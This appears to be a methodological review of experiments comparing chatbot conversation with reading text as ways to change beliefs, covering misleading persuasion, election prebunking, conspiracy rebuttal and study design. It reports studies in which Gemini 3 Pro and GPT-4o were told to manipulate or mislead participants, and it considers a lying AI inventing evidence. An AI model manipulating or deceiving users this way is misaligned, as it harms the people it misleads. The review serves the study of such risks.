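The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues had far more participants, with 10,101 across nine experiments covering three subjects and three countries. Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. For public policy, they rated their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. For health, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. For example, one sleeping tablet worked quickly but left some users groggy in the morning, while the other was slower and gentler.

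About a third of the participants then turned over six cards, all favouring the same side. The researchers presented the cards as summaries of opinions found through Google for policies, analysts' views for funds, and reviews by focus group members for supplements. For the funds and supplements, three cards praised one option and three criticised the other. The remaining participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

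#### What counted as a change

The researchers counted two outcomes, and each participant was eligible for only one. People who already leaned towards the side that the cards or the chatbot favoured, or who started at exactly 50, could show a strengthened belief. This required moving at least half of the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale. For example, somebody who started at 40 and met a chatbot arguing against the policy had to finish at 20 or below. People who started on the opposite side could show a reversed belief, which required crossing the midpoint. Somebody who started at 40 and met a chatbot arguing for the policy had to finish above 50.

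Akbulut and colleagues compared the chatbot with the cards using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among participants in the finance experiments who already leaned the right way, 316 of those who talked with the manipulative chatbot strengthened their preference and 328 did not. Among those who saw the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

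$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} = \frac{0.963}{0.202} \approx 4.76$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards did equally well. The chatbot strengthened the preferences of 49.1% of participants, and the cards strengthened those of 16.8%, so the odds ratio of 4.76 corresponds to about three times as many people, not nearly five. The table gives the percentages, calculated from the researchers' counts, with the odds ratio relative to the cards in brackets.

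| Subject and outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 46.8% | 55.1% (1.39) | 56.2% (1.46) |
| Policy, reversed | 31.5% | 45.7% (1.83) | about 49% (2.10) |
| Finance, strengthened | 16.8% | 41.7% (3.53) | 49.1% (4.76) |
| Finance, reversed | 35.2% | 62.3% (3.05) | 65.1% (3.44) |
| Health, strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% (0.73) | 58.7% (1.04) |
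| Health, reversed | 46.3% | 40.7% (0.79) | 55.1% (1.42) |

On policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot were significantly better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and at strengthening them. On health, only the manipulative version was significantly better, and only at reversing preferences (p = 0.035). The version that only had a hidden goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening preferences (p = 0.041). It also reversed them less often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

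#### Why health came out differently

Akbulut and colleagues conclude from the odds ratios that the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, but an odds ratio depends on the cards as much as on the chatbot. With only a hidden goal, the chatbot strengthened the preferences of 50.0% of eligible people on health and 41.7% on finance. Its odds ratio is higher on finance because the finance cards strengthened so few people's preferences. The chatbot did reverse the preferences of a larger share of people on finance (62.3%) than on health (40.7%). People also rated different things in each of the three subjects, so even the percentages are only roughly comparable.

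The researchers note that the health cards were unusually persuasive, and think that reviews by ordinary users may have appealed to people more than analysts' opinions or search results did. The review "I was out cold in 15 minutes!", for example, is more vivid than an analyst's warning about slow growth. If they are right, an experimenter could make the same chatbot look dangerous or harmless by choosing what the comparison group reads.

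The chatbot also seems to have performed worse on health. On a five-point scale, participants who talked with the hidden-goal version rated its knowledge at 2.78 on health, 4.06 on finance and 4.32 on policy, and its repetitiveness at 4.25, 3.90 and 3.22. The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it keep to the information in its instructions. A chatbot that repeats a few facts about a sleeping tablet gives people less information than six new reviews do, however many messages they exchange with it. This fits the claim-dose explanation and the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the DeepMind researchers did not count the claims in either format, so the repetitiveness ratings are only indirect evidence of how many the chatbot made.

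On the other two subjects, the difference in content favored the chatbot. The cards contained six fixed arguments, while the chatbot could keep adding new ones, answer objections and explain what a fund invests in. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation helped people understand the technical side of the investment task. If so, some people may have changed their allocation because they had learned something true, and the study counts them the same as people the chatbot tricked.

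#### Actions and countries

The researchers also gave people the chance to act. On policy, 33.6% of those who saw the cards were willing to sign a petition for the side the cards favoured, compared with 38.8% for the hidden-goal chatbot and 40.3% for the manipulative one. Both differences were significant, but differences in donations to a campaign group were not. On finance, 52.1% of people put bonus money into their chosen strategy after the cards, compared with 59.9% and 62.3% after the two chatbots. On health, neither chatbot made people significantly more likely to pay for a trial of the supplement or to ask for a health adviser. The campaign groups and supplements were invented, but participants believed they were giving up real money.

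Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. On policy and health, for example, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up or pay. For these comparisons, the researchers pooled the people who saw the cards with those who talked with the chatbot, so the results do not show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards differed by country.

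### Comparing the three

| | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | GPT-4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| People per group | 36 | 50 | About 1,000 to 1,200 for each subject |
| What the chatbot competed with | A misleading summary | A survey and a scripted chatbot | Six slanted cards |
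| What the formats shared | The article and a mix of true and false points | Every question, including the misleading ones | The favoured side, but not the arguments |
| Outcome | Memory of an article | Memory of a recording | Opinions and preferences |

The experiment by Chan and colleagues has the best-matched content, and the one by Akbulut and colleagues has by far the best chance of detecting a difference. Akbulut and colleagues had about 600 people on each side of a comparison, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly eight percentage points when the percentages are near 50%. With 50 people per group, Chan and colleagues would need an effect of more than half a standard deviation to have the same chance. The larger sample measures the difference between a chatbot and a set of cards precisely, but it can't show how much of that difference comes from the chance to reply.

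If every answer about a planted detail counts separately, the odds ratio for the generative police chatbot versus the scripted one is about 1.6 immediately and 1.5 after a week. In a rough comparison, that is close to the policy results in the DeepMind study (1.39 to 2.10), well below the finance results and above most of the health ones. The similarity to the policy results is suggestive at best, because the police chatbot study measured memory of details such as a tattoo, while the policy results measured support for a policy.

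Measuring memory has an advantage, because anybody who remembers a car is mistaken, whereas opinions about a fund or a policy can't be marked as errors in this way. The DeepMind study therefore measures how far a chatbot can influence people, while the two memory experiments measure how far it can lead them into error.

But a false memory of a recording differs from the beliefs people usually take away from an AI's answer. The participants had seen the robbery or read the article shortly before the chatbot misled them, so they could in principle have compared its claims with what they remembered. The man can't do that unless he already knows the research on his supplement, so an ordinary user might be easier to mislead than the participants were. On the other hand, somebody deciding what to swallow every day has more reason to be careful than a participant recalling whether a stranger in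 a recording had a tattoo. Hedrih makes a similar point about the articles, which had no particular personal relevance for participants and were their only source of information, whereas people in everyday life can compare several sources.

In every misleading or slanted condition of the three experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to plant or defend a particular impression. The exact instruction made a difference. On health, Gemini 3 Pro reversed the preferences of 55.1% of people when told to manipulate them and 40.7% when told not to deceive them, compared with 46.3% for the cards. An assistant that simply makes a mistake differs even more from one told to mislead, because it has no goal that would lead it to tell a doubtful user that most people saw the tattoo.

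## Experiments in which both formats carried accurate content

Some researchers have compared reading with conversation when the AI was trying to correct false beliefs. For example, if a man wrongly believed that scientists had tested his supplement, an assistant could correct him in a short article or in a chat, and a researcher could measure which changed his mind more. As with the experiments on political persuasion, whatever makes conversation more convincing here might also make falsehoods more convincing.

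### Warnings about election rumours

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written warnings around the 2024 US presidential election. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it in full. YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024 and questioned 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, when they knew who had won.

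Voters first rated their agreement with false rumours from 0 to 10. The researchers then randomly gave them either a warning or a placebo, such as a text about making a plan to vote, and delivered it as either an article or a chat. Each warning covered either voting by non-citizens or errors in the lists of registered voters. Everyone then read two published articles that made such claims, for instance that thousands of dead people were still on the lists in New Mexico, and rated the rumours again.

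GPT-4o wrote the articles and ran the chats. The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced a rumour, presented the arguments from the matching article, asked for a reaction and answered questions before moving on. Readers and chat participants therefore got the same core arguments, but the chatbot could also draw on facts from a US government agency and on GPT-4o's general knowledge.

Across both formats, the warnings lowered agreement with the rumour by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points at the second survey, compared with the placebo. The table shows the immediate effects by format, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.

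| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Article | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumour the warning covered | −0.610 (0.160) | −0.268 (0.057) |
| Agreement with a rumour on the other topic | −0.642 (0.264) | −0.422 (0.095) |
| Confidence in the national vote count | 0.000 (0.100) | +0.162 (0.036) |

Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chat would work better. The article's estimated effect on belief in the rumour itself was more than twice the chat's, but they describe the formats as performing comparably because the article's estimate is so imprecise.

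Much of that imprecision comes from the design. The researchers sent about 90% of voters to the chat, which they saw as the main way of delivering the warnings, so 4,808 people had the chat and only 624 had the article. The smaller group limits how precisely anyone can compare the two. An evenly split experiment would need only

$$\frac{4 \times 4{,}808 \times 624}{4{,}808 + 624} \approx 2{,}209$$

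people to compare the formats equally well, so more than half of the sample added nothing to that comparison. The standard errors in the table also give the smallest difference between formats that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting:

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{0.160^2 + 0.057^2} \approx 0.48$$

The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference between formats only if that difference was at least 1.5 times the whole effect of the warnings. By the same calculation, an even split would have lowered this threshold to about 0.30.

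Even so, any immediate advantage for the chat was probably tiny. In an analysis that adjusts for starting ratings, the article did better by 0.311 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.66, so it may have been no better than the chat or much better. The results a week or so later were more uncertain, and a modest advantage for the chat at that point remains possible.

The chat may have had a smaller effect partly because 30.8% of the people assigned to it wrote fewer than three messages. The researchers kept these people in the main analysis to preserve the random assignment, but including them dilutes the chat's measured effect. About 67% of the people whose chatbot carried a warning wrote at least three messages. If the warning had no effect on the rest, its effect on the active users would be 0.268 / 0.67 = 0.40 points, still below the article's 0.61. People can skim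 an article too, so the article's figure may also be diluted.

The chat had the larger estimated effect on confidence in the national vote count, although the difference between formats was not significant. Linegar and colleagues tentatively suggest that being able to ask for clarification may matter more for a broad judgement like this one, while the facts alone may be enough to weaken a specific rumour. Trust in elections is also closer to an attitude than to a belief.

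### Conspiracy theories in the days after an attack

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, found a clear advantage for conversation when an AI argued against conspiracy theories. They ran one experiment with 472 American adults 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other with 1,042 adults 6 to 8 days after the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025.

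All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. They described their theory in their own words, rated it from 0 to 100, and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first talked with a Google Gemini model that tried to reduce their belief, the second read a list of the facts then available about the event, and the third chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The table shows how much more the persuasive dialogue changed people's beliefs than the list did.

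| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −5.60 (p = 0.004) | −6.48 (p < 0.001) |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | −3.20 (p = 0.054) | −5.92 (p < 0.001) |
| Hidden factors lie behind the event | −4.50 (p = 0.018) | −6.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Trust in the official explanation | −0.08 (p = 0.999) | +2.20 (p = 0.17) |

Compared with the irrelevant chat, the dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment. These reductions were 5.60 and 6.48 points larger than the list's, so the list lowered belief by only about 1.35 and 1.00 points. The dialogue had no significant advantage over the list on trust in the official explanation in either experiment.

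The list and the dialogue made different arguments, even if they drew on the same facts. The researchers used an LLM to sort the AI's sentences by persuasion strategy and compared these dialogues with ones about older conspiracy theories. In the experiment on the man who shot at Trump, about whom little was known, the AI relied on evidence and reasoning 9.7 percentage points less. It more often urged caution when little is known, asked questions that prompted reflection and directed people to credible sources. In the Kirk experiment, where more information was available, it emphasized the harm of conspiracy theories more. A list of facts doesn't urge caution, ask questions, direct people to sources or emphasize harm, and it can't address a theory that a participant has just written down.

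The experiment therefore compares a tailored rebuttal with a bare list. An essay that made the general case for waiting until investigators know more, or one that rebutted the most popular theories, might have narrowed the gap. The election articles already contained the refutation, which is probably one reason the election chat showed no similar advantage.

An earlier preprint with the same title covered only the Trump experiment and reported a sample of 789 adults, while the August 2026 version reports 472 for the same experiment. The smaller number may leave out people who did not believe any theory about the shooting, but neither abstract explains the change. Both versions report an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, but the later one measures it against the irrelevant chat alone, and the earlier one apparently against both comparison groups together.

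The researchers also surveyed participants again after later events, but they combined the people who had read the list with those who had had the irrelevant chat, so the results don't show whether the effects of a conversation last longer than those of a text. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a gunman on his property. People who had talked with the persuasive AI had about half the odds of the combined group of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the incident. After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a later attack on a church in Michigan, and the dialogue had made no significant difference to their conspiracy beliefs about it (p = 0.75). Belief in general conspiracy theories, such as secret groups controlling world events, was 3.33 points lower among those who had had the dialogue (p = 0.044).

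Altay and colleagues (2022) also matched the arguments in an experiment on genetically modified food, and their chatbot was no more effective than a list of the same arguments. Conversation had no advantage either in the American experiment by Argyle and colleagues, where messages and conversations made similar main arguments. The most likely explanation is that conversation gains most of its advantage from arguments that the text leaves out. The conspiracy experiments don't contradict this, since they compared conversation with a list of facts, which is about the weakest text they could have used.

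### Judging new claims without the AI

A conversation might also teach people to judge claims for themselves. If talking with an assistant taught the man to ask whether anyone had looked when he reads that "no study has found" something, he would be harder to mislead next time, even by a text he can't question. Two recent studies tested people again later, without access to the AI.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, studied genuine photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore, between October 2024 and February 2025. One photograph showed Singapore's president with the president of Ukraine, but the caption said that the visitor was New Zealand's prime minister. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of just over 1,000 each:

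- The control group saw unrelated news and got no fact-check.
- The second group got links to sources.
- The third group read a written explanation of what was wrong.
- The fourth group talked with a chatbot running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which asked them in five steps whether the picture, caption, source and evidence fitted together and gave its verdict only at the end.

Jaidka and colleagues give their sample as about 2,200 people, which probably counts the control group and one other group at a time.

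Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.097 standard deviations (p = 0.023). The group with the written explanation was ahead of the control group by 0.042 (p = 0.312) and the group with links by 0.019 (p = 0.650). Jaidka and colleagues call the chatbot's gain the largest of the three, but they tested each group against the control group and did not test the chatbot against the written explanation. The gap between those two is 0.055 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.043 for groups of this size, so it could easily have arisen by chance (p is roughly 0.2). All three fact-checks reduced willingness to share false claims by nearly the same amount (0.109 to 0.122 standard deviations).

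About a week later, people judged claims without help. Relative to the control group, the chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.100 points since the first session on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.090), while the other two groups' scores had hardly changed. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the more interactive a correction is, the faster its benefit fades, because people come to trust the verdict and don't practise the checks themselves.

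The same pattern would appear if every benefit faded, because the groups that gained little in the first session had little to lose. By one of the researchers' estimates, the chatbot group initially gained 0.073 points on this scale, so a loss of 0.100 would put it about 0.03 points below the control group, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit seems to have vanished, but this is poor evidence that the chatbot left people worse off.

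The Indian results are more worrying. In one analysis, the chatbot group's decline was substantial (0.378 standard deviations, p < 0.001) and about as large for claims the chatbot had never discussed. But other analyses of the Indian data gave weaker results, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between the three countries (p = 0.77).

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, then discussed their judgements for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with Google searches. The researchers tested the system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so the chatbot was likely to steer people towards the right answer. After each session, participants judged new items alone.

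Accuracy rose by 21% on average while people had the AI's help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than in the first session. Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect false news. But all 67 people talked with the AI, and their scores were compared only with their own earlier ones. They may have grown tired of the task, or the later items may have been harder. Without a group that read fact-checks instead, it is unclear whether conversation contributed to the decline.

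Jaidka and colleagues describe an experiment that compared the two formats directly. Jaidka and Furniturewala gave 894 people in the United States and India the same political information through either a chatbot or a static list. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true information from false. Similarly, in a loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could question an AI about its advice relied on it more when it was wrong. If conversation makes people overestimate how well they understand accurate information, it might do the same with a misleading answer.

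### Whether results for accurate content carry over

The experiments above estimate how much more beliefs shift after talking with an AI than after reading its answer when the content is accurate. Applying their results to misleading answers requires assuming that this difference is about the same when the AI is spreading a false belief.

One reason to assume so is that conversation can have equal power in both directions, as it did in the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, where GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. But this covers only half of the calculation, because D also depends on reading:

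$$D_{\text{true}} = T_{\text{talk}} - T_{\text{read}} \qquad D_{\text{false}} = F_{\text{talk}} - F_{\text{read}}$$

In a made-up example, talking with an AI moves people 13 points towards either a true or a false belief, and reading the truth moves them 8, so conversation has a 5-point advantage for the truth. Its advantage for the falsehood is also 5 points if reading the falsehood moves people 8 points, but only 1 point if reading it moves them 12. The experiment with GPT-4o had no group that only read the AI's case, so its results fit both possibilities. GPT-4o also stopped being equally persuasive in both directions when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims.

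Follow-up questions give a reason to expect a difference. Someone who questions an accurate answer will usually hear more evidence for the truth. Someone who questions a misleading answer may hear the fact that exposes it. If e is the part of the false belief shift that such questions prevent, and nothing else differs between the two cases, then

$$D_{\text{false}} = D_{\text{true}} - e$$

On this view, experiments with accurate content overestimate how much conversation deepens false beliefs. Chat's 5.60-point advantage in the Trump experiment would shrink to 2.60 points if questions prevented 3 points of the shift. In the election experiment, where chat had no advantage, any benefit from questions would make conversation the safer format.

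The size of e depends on how many people challenge what they hear, and logs from the study by Jaidka and colleagues suggest that few do. At the end of each conversation, the chatbot summarised its findings and asked whether the participant wanted to continue. Only 76 of 6,280 logged conversations contain a substantive reply, and in most of those the participant accepted the verdict. One wrote, "I will accept this as fact." The script left little room for argument, and some people may have raised their doubts earlier. Participants may also have been right to accept the verdict, but someone who accepts a correct verdict without questioning it would probably accept a wrong one too.

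The equation also assumes that an honest AI and a misleading one have equally good material. In the days after the attack on Trump, an honest AI had few facts and could often only advise patience. An AI free to lie could have invented an accomplice, a motive and a leaked document whenever somebody asked. With each further turn, the lying AI could add more made-up evidence, while the honest one would run out of facts. Conversation could then help a falsehood more than it helps the truth, and experiments with accurate content would underestimate the danger of talking with a misleading AI.

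An assistant that misleads with true statements can tell the man about the sleep trials, but it can't invent a liver test, and it has to avoid the one fact that would correct him. An honest but mistaken assistant may repeat its mistake, but it has no reason to invent evidence for it. For these two kinds of assistant, the results for accurate content are more plausibly an upper limit on the harm that conversation adds.

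The participants also differ from most people who ask an AI a question. In the conspiracy experiments, they already held a false belief and had written down their reasons, so the AI had something specific to rebut. The man with the supplement may have no opinion about whether anybody has tested it until he reads the assistant's first reply. In that case, the AI would have less to tailor its arguments to, but he would also have no earlier belief that might make him resist the false one.

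## Giving both groups comparable content

In a static arm, the researcher chooses the text and knows what everyone saw, but participants in an interactive arm influence what they read through their questions, so an experiment in which 500 people talk with an AI can contain 500 different treatments. For example, one man might ask an assistant whether anyone has studied a supplement's effect on the liver and learn that nobody has. Another might ask the same assistant about the supplement's price and dose, and also read about three sleep trials and a purity certificate.

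In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis on attitudes to policies such as legal kidney markets, Sheen (2025) suggests that psychologists long hesitated to study persuasion in conversation because they could not standardise a conversation and also keep it natural. Language models solve part of the problem. Sheen told GPT-3.5 to use one type of argument with each group, capped its messages at 100 words and gave participants three chances to reply. Everyone in a group therefore talked to a chatbot with the same instructions, but they still read different words.

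The difficulty also makes it hard to combine results from different experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, rates experiments by how interactive they were, from a single message to a debate over several turns. Two experiments with the same rating can still differ in what the AI told people and how much it told them.

### What "the effect of conversation" can mean

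Medical statisticians have a similar problem. In *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) examine what a study estimates when one label covers several different treatments. Their 2011 working paper of the same title gives the example of surgery, where patients' outcomes depend on the surgeon. "The effect of surgery" is then an average over surgeons, weighted by how many patients each one treats.

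For conversations, let Y(read) be the change in a participant's belief after reading the text, and Y(talk, k) the change after a particular conversation k. Let K be the conversation that this participant would in fact have. The overall effect of conversation, averaged over participants, is

$$E[Y(\text{talk}, K)] - E[Y(\text{read})]$$

VanderWeele and Hernán show that a study can estimate this quantity without recording which version of the treatment each person received, as long as it assigns the treatment at random. The estimate compares a policy where everybody talks with the assistant, in whatever conversation they would naturally have, with a policy where everybody reads.

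The same assistant can produce different results with different participants. Suppose reading the supplement reply moves people 12 points towards the false belief. Talking with the assistant moves them 20 points towards it if they never ask who tested the supplement, and 10 points away from it if they do. If 20% of participants ask, the average after talking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 20 = 14, and conversation looks 2 points worse than reading. If 50% ask, the average is 5, and conversation looks 7 points better. Each result would be correct for the people in that experiment.

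A researcher may also want to know the effect of one particular conversation, such as the one in which the man learns that nobody has run a test. Randomly assigning people to talk or read doesn't isolate that effect, because researchers can't randomly assign who thinks of a question. People who ask who tested a product are probably more sceptical to begin with, so the gap between their beliefs and everyone else's reflects their scepticism as well as the answer they got.

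VanderWeele and Hernán add that a treatment may beat the control on average even though some rarely used version of the control would beat every version of the treatment. Likewise, an experiment might find that talking with the assistant misleads people less than reading its usual answer, but a text stating plainly that "Nobody has tested this supplement's effect on the liver" might still mislead them less than any conversation.

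### What people infer from the format

Two groups given the same words may still make different assumptions about them. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments that ask people about invented scenarios. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead people to the same beliefs about everything except the feature the researcher means to vary.

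In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read in July 2015 about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then ran placebo tests, which asked about features that this label should not affect, such as the country's region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups' answers differed significantly on every feature. For instance, people told that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich and mostly Christian. Any difference in their support for an attack could therefore have come from those assumptions.

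Giving both groups the same facts does not ensure information equivalence, because readers may make different assumptions about the text in each format. A man who reads the supplement reply in a chat window may assume that the AI just wrote it for him and would have warned him of any known danger, while a man who reads the same words as an article may assume that an editor checked them. These assumptions are part of the effect if the researcher wants to know what each format does in ordinary use, but they confound a study of what the ability to ask questions does. A placebo test could detect them by asking both groups whether they think a pharmacist checked the text.

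Dafoe and colleagues also tested remedies. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract did not help. Adding details, such as the country's alliances, made the groups' beliefs more alike on those details and closely related ones, but not on others. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the feature, such as an assassin's bullet that either killed the president and ended democracy or only wounded him.

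An experiment on format could tell all participants that the assistant can answer questions and that a coin toss will decide who may ask them. The researcher should also state the odds. In another of the team's experiments, winners and losers of a lottery for subsidised childcare still differed in some of their assumptions about the firm, perhaps because they guessed differently at how many places there were. Telling readers about the coin toss has a drawback, though, because those who lose the chance to ask may start wondering what there was to ask about.

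### Four ways to control the content

Researchers can limit the differences in content in four main ways.

| Design | What the researcher holds fixed | What still differs between reading and talking | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-matched design | The main facts and arguments | Order, repetition, tailoring, time, the participant's own writing | The AI must keep to a list |
| Scripted chatbot | Every AI message | Chat window, pace, the participant's own writing | The AI ignores what people write |
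| Yoked transcript | Every word on both sides | Who asked the questions, and whom the replies were meant for | People read a stranger's conversation |
| Common-first-answer design | The first answer | Everything after it | People get an answer to a question they may not care about |

#### Matching the facts

In an information-matched design, the group that reads and the group that talks with the AI get the same facts and arguments. A researcher might list eight claims, put them all in an article, and instruct the AI to present all eight before the conversation ends.

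The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* did not give the groups comparable content. Participants answered reasoning questions and then received advice, either by discussing the question with an LLM for up to five minutes or by reading a single line such as "The correct answer is: A". Conversation was substantially more persuasive, but the single line gave no reasons. A paragraph explaining why the answer was A might have closed much of the gap.

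Linegar and colleagues matched the main arguments in their election warnings, but their chatbot could add facts of its own. A stricter experiment would limit the chatbot and the article to the same list of facts. The researcher would then have to decide whether to list the fact that nobody has tested the supplement. If the list leaves it out, the assistant must dodge the man's question about who tested the supplement, and the experiment rules out the main way in which conversation could correct him. If the list includes it, the article must include it too and no longer misleads anybody. Matching the facts therefore works for testing whether conversation makes the same claims more convincing, but it can't show whether follow-up questions expose a misleading answer.

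Researchers can check afterwards whether both groups got comparable content by counting claims. For *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a language model to extract every factual claim that GPT-4 made in an experiment where it argued against conspiracy theories. In an ordinary conversation, GPT-4 made 26.2 claims on average, in 1,226 words. Many people would skim an article that long, so the two groups could be given the same facts but take in different numbers of them.

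The two groups may not need exactly the same number of claims. When the researchers told GPT-4 to be as brief as it could while still persuading, it made 17.7 claims in 588 words, and belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in ordinary conversations. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for political persuasion, making 8.5 fewer claims would reduce the effect by only about 2.6 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

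#### Fixing the AI's messages

A scripted chatbot gives everyone in the interactive group the same AI text, which the static group can read as an article. If the two groups end up with different beliefs, the difference comes from the chat window, the pace and the interactive group's own writing. Researchers can add a third group that talks freely with the AI to measure the combined effect of replies that respond to what people write and the tailoring and extra claims that come with them.

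The script has to make sense whatever people write. Chan and colleagues managed this with a police interview, in which each question needed only a short answer and the next question could follow any answer. A conversation about the supplement is harder to script. A man who asks, "Has anyone studied it?" and gets a paragraph about capsule sizes may decide that the assistant is broken or hiding something, and trust it less. The experiment would then overstate what contingent replies add in ordinary use, because the scripted chatbot would be worse than a text that nobody expects to answer questions.

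Letting participants choose from a menu of questions would avoid the absurd replies. But including "Has anyone studied it?" would alert people to the missing fact even if they would never have thought of it, and leaving it out would make the correction impossible.

#### Giving one person's conversation to another

In a yoked-transcript design, one participant talks with the assistant and a second participant reads the conversation. Schober and Clark's overhearers, who listened to tapes of other people's conversations, were in a similar position. The procedure has four steps:

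1. Everybody rates the claim, for example that researchers have tested the supplement's effect on the liver.
2. Chance decides whether each person talks with the assistant, reads a standard text or reads a conversation.
3. The researcher gives each reader in the third group a transcript from somebody in the first group, including the short conversations of people who gave up early.
4. Everybody rates the claim again.

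Suppose that the belief shift towards the false claim is 10 points for the standard text, 16 for reading another person's conversation and 18 for talking. The gap between the standard text and talking then splits in two:

$$18 - 10 = \underbrace{(16 - 10)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(18 - 16)}_{\text{taking part}} = 6 + 2$$

Content accounts for 6 of the 8 points, and taking part in the conversation accounts for the other 2. A researcher who had compared only the standard text with the conversation might have credited all 8 points to the chance to reply, even though reading the same content would produce most of the difference.

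The transcript probably contains more claims than the standard text and repeats them more often. It looks like a chat, and it shows a stranger asking questions and apparently accepting the answers, which may reassure the reader. A researcher who wants to reduce these differences can make the standard text as long as a typical transcript and show it in a chat window too.

VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a comparable idea in exercise research. To estimate how much heart disease there would be if everybody exercised at least 30 minutes a day, researchers can imagine giving each inactive person the exercise time of a randomly chosen active person with similar characteristics. A yoked design can do the same with transcripts by giving each reader the conversation of somebody who started with a similar belief.

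However, the assistant fitted its replies to the person it was talking with, not to the reader. If the transcript comes from the man whose brother damaged his liver with a painkiller, and the assistant spent three replies comparing the painkiller with the supplement, a reader who has never worried about painkillers may find the comparison irrelevant. The 2 points attributed to taking part therefore include the advantage of getting arguments tailored to the participant.

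A fourth group can separate the two. All participants write down their reasons for believing or doubting the claim before they are randomly assigned to a group. In the fourth group, the AI uses each person's reasons to write a text as long as a typical conversation, with about as many claims. Participants read the text but can't reply. Suppose this group's belief shift is 17 points.

| Group | Belief shift | Added by this step |
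|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 10 | |
| Another person's conversation | 16 | 6, content |
| Text fitted to the reader's own reasons | 17 | 1, tailoring |
| Talking with the AI | 18 | 1, taking part |

Half of the apparent effect of taking part in a conversation came from tailoring. The table relies on the assumption that tailoring adds as much for a reader as for someone in a conversation, which might not be true. A tailored argument could have more effect when the person can object to it and get a reply.

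The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory. They first wrote down their reasons for believing it. Some then had a conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, some read a single message that responded to those reasons, and the rest chatted about something unrelated.

| Group | Fall in belief | Started above 50 and ended below it | Dropped out |
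|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14.6 points | 23.1% | 5.1% |
| Single tailored message | 11.8 points | 16.8% | 0.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 points | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect (uncertainty range 58% to 101%). More people dropped out of the conversation, which could have made it look more effective than it was if the people who left were the ones it hadn't convinced. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original beliefs, the gap between the two formats shrank from about 2.8 points to 2.2.

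The 2.8-point gap probably reflects some extra content as well as taking part, because the AI sent several messages in the conversation and only one to the other group. Taking part may therefore have added less than 2.8 points. The AI was also arguing for the truth, and people's replies might make more or less difference if it argued for a falsehood. The experiment had no group that read a generic text, so it can't show how much the tailoring added.

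Splitting the gap requires many participants. With about 700 people in the two main groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points. Detecting the 2 points in the invented example with the same probability would take about (4.6 / 2)² = 5.3 times as many people, or roughly 3,700 across both groups. Detecting 1 point would take nearly 15,000.

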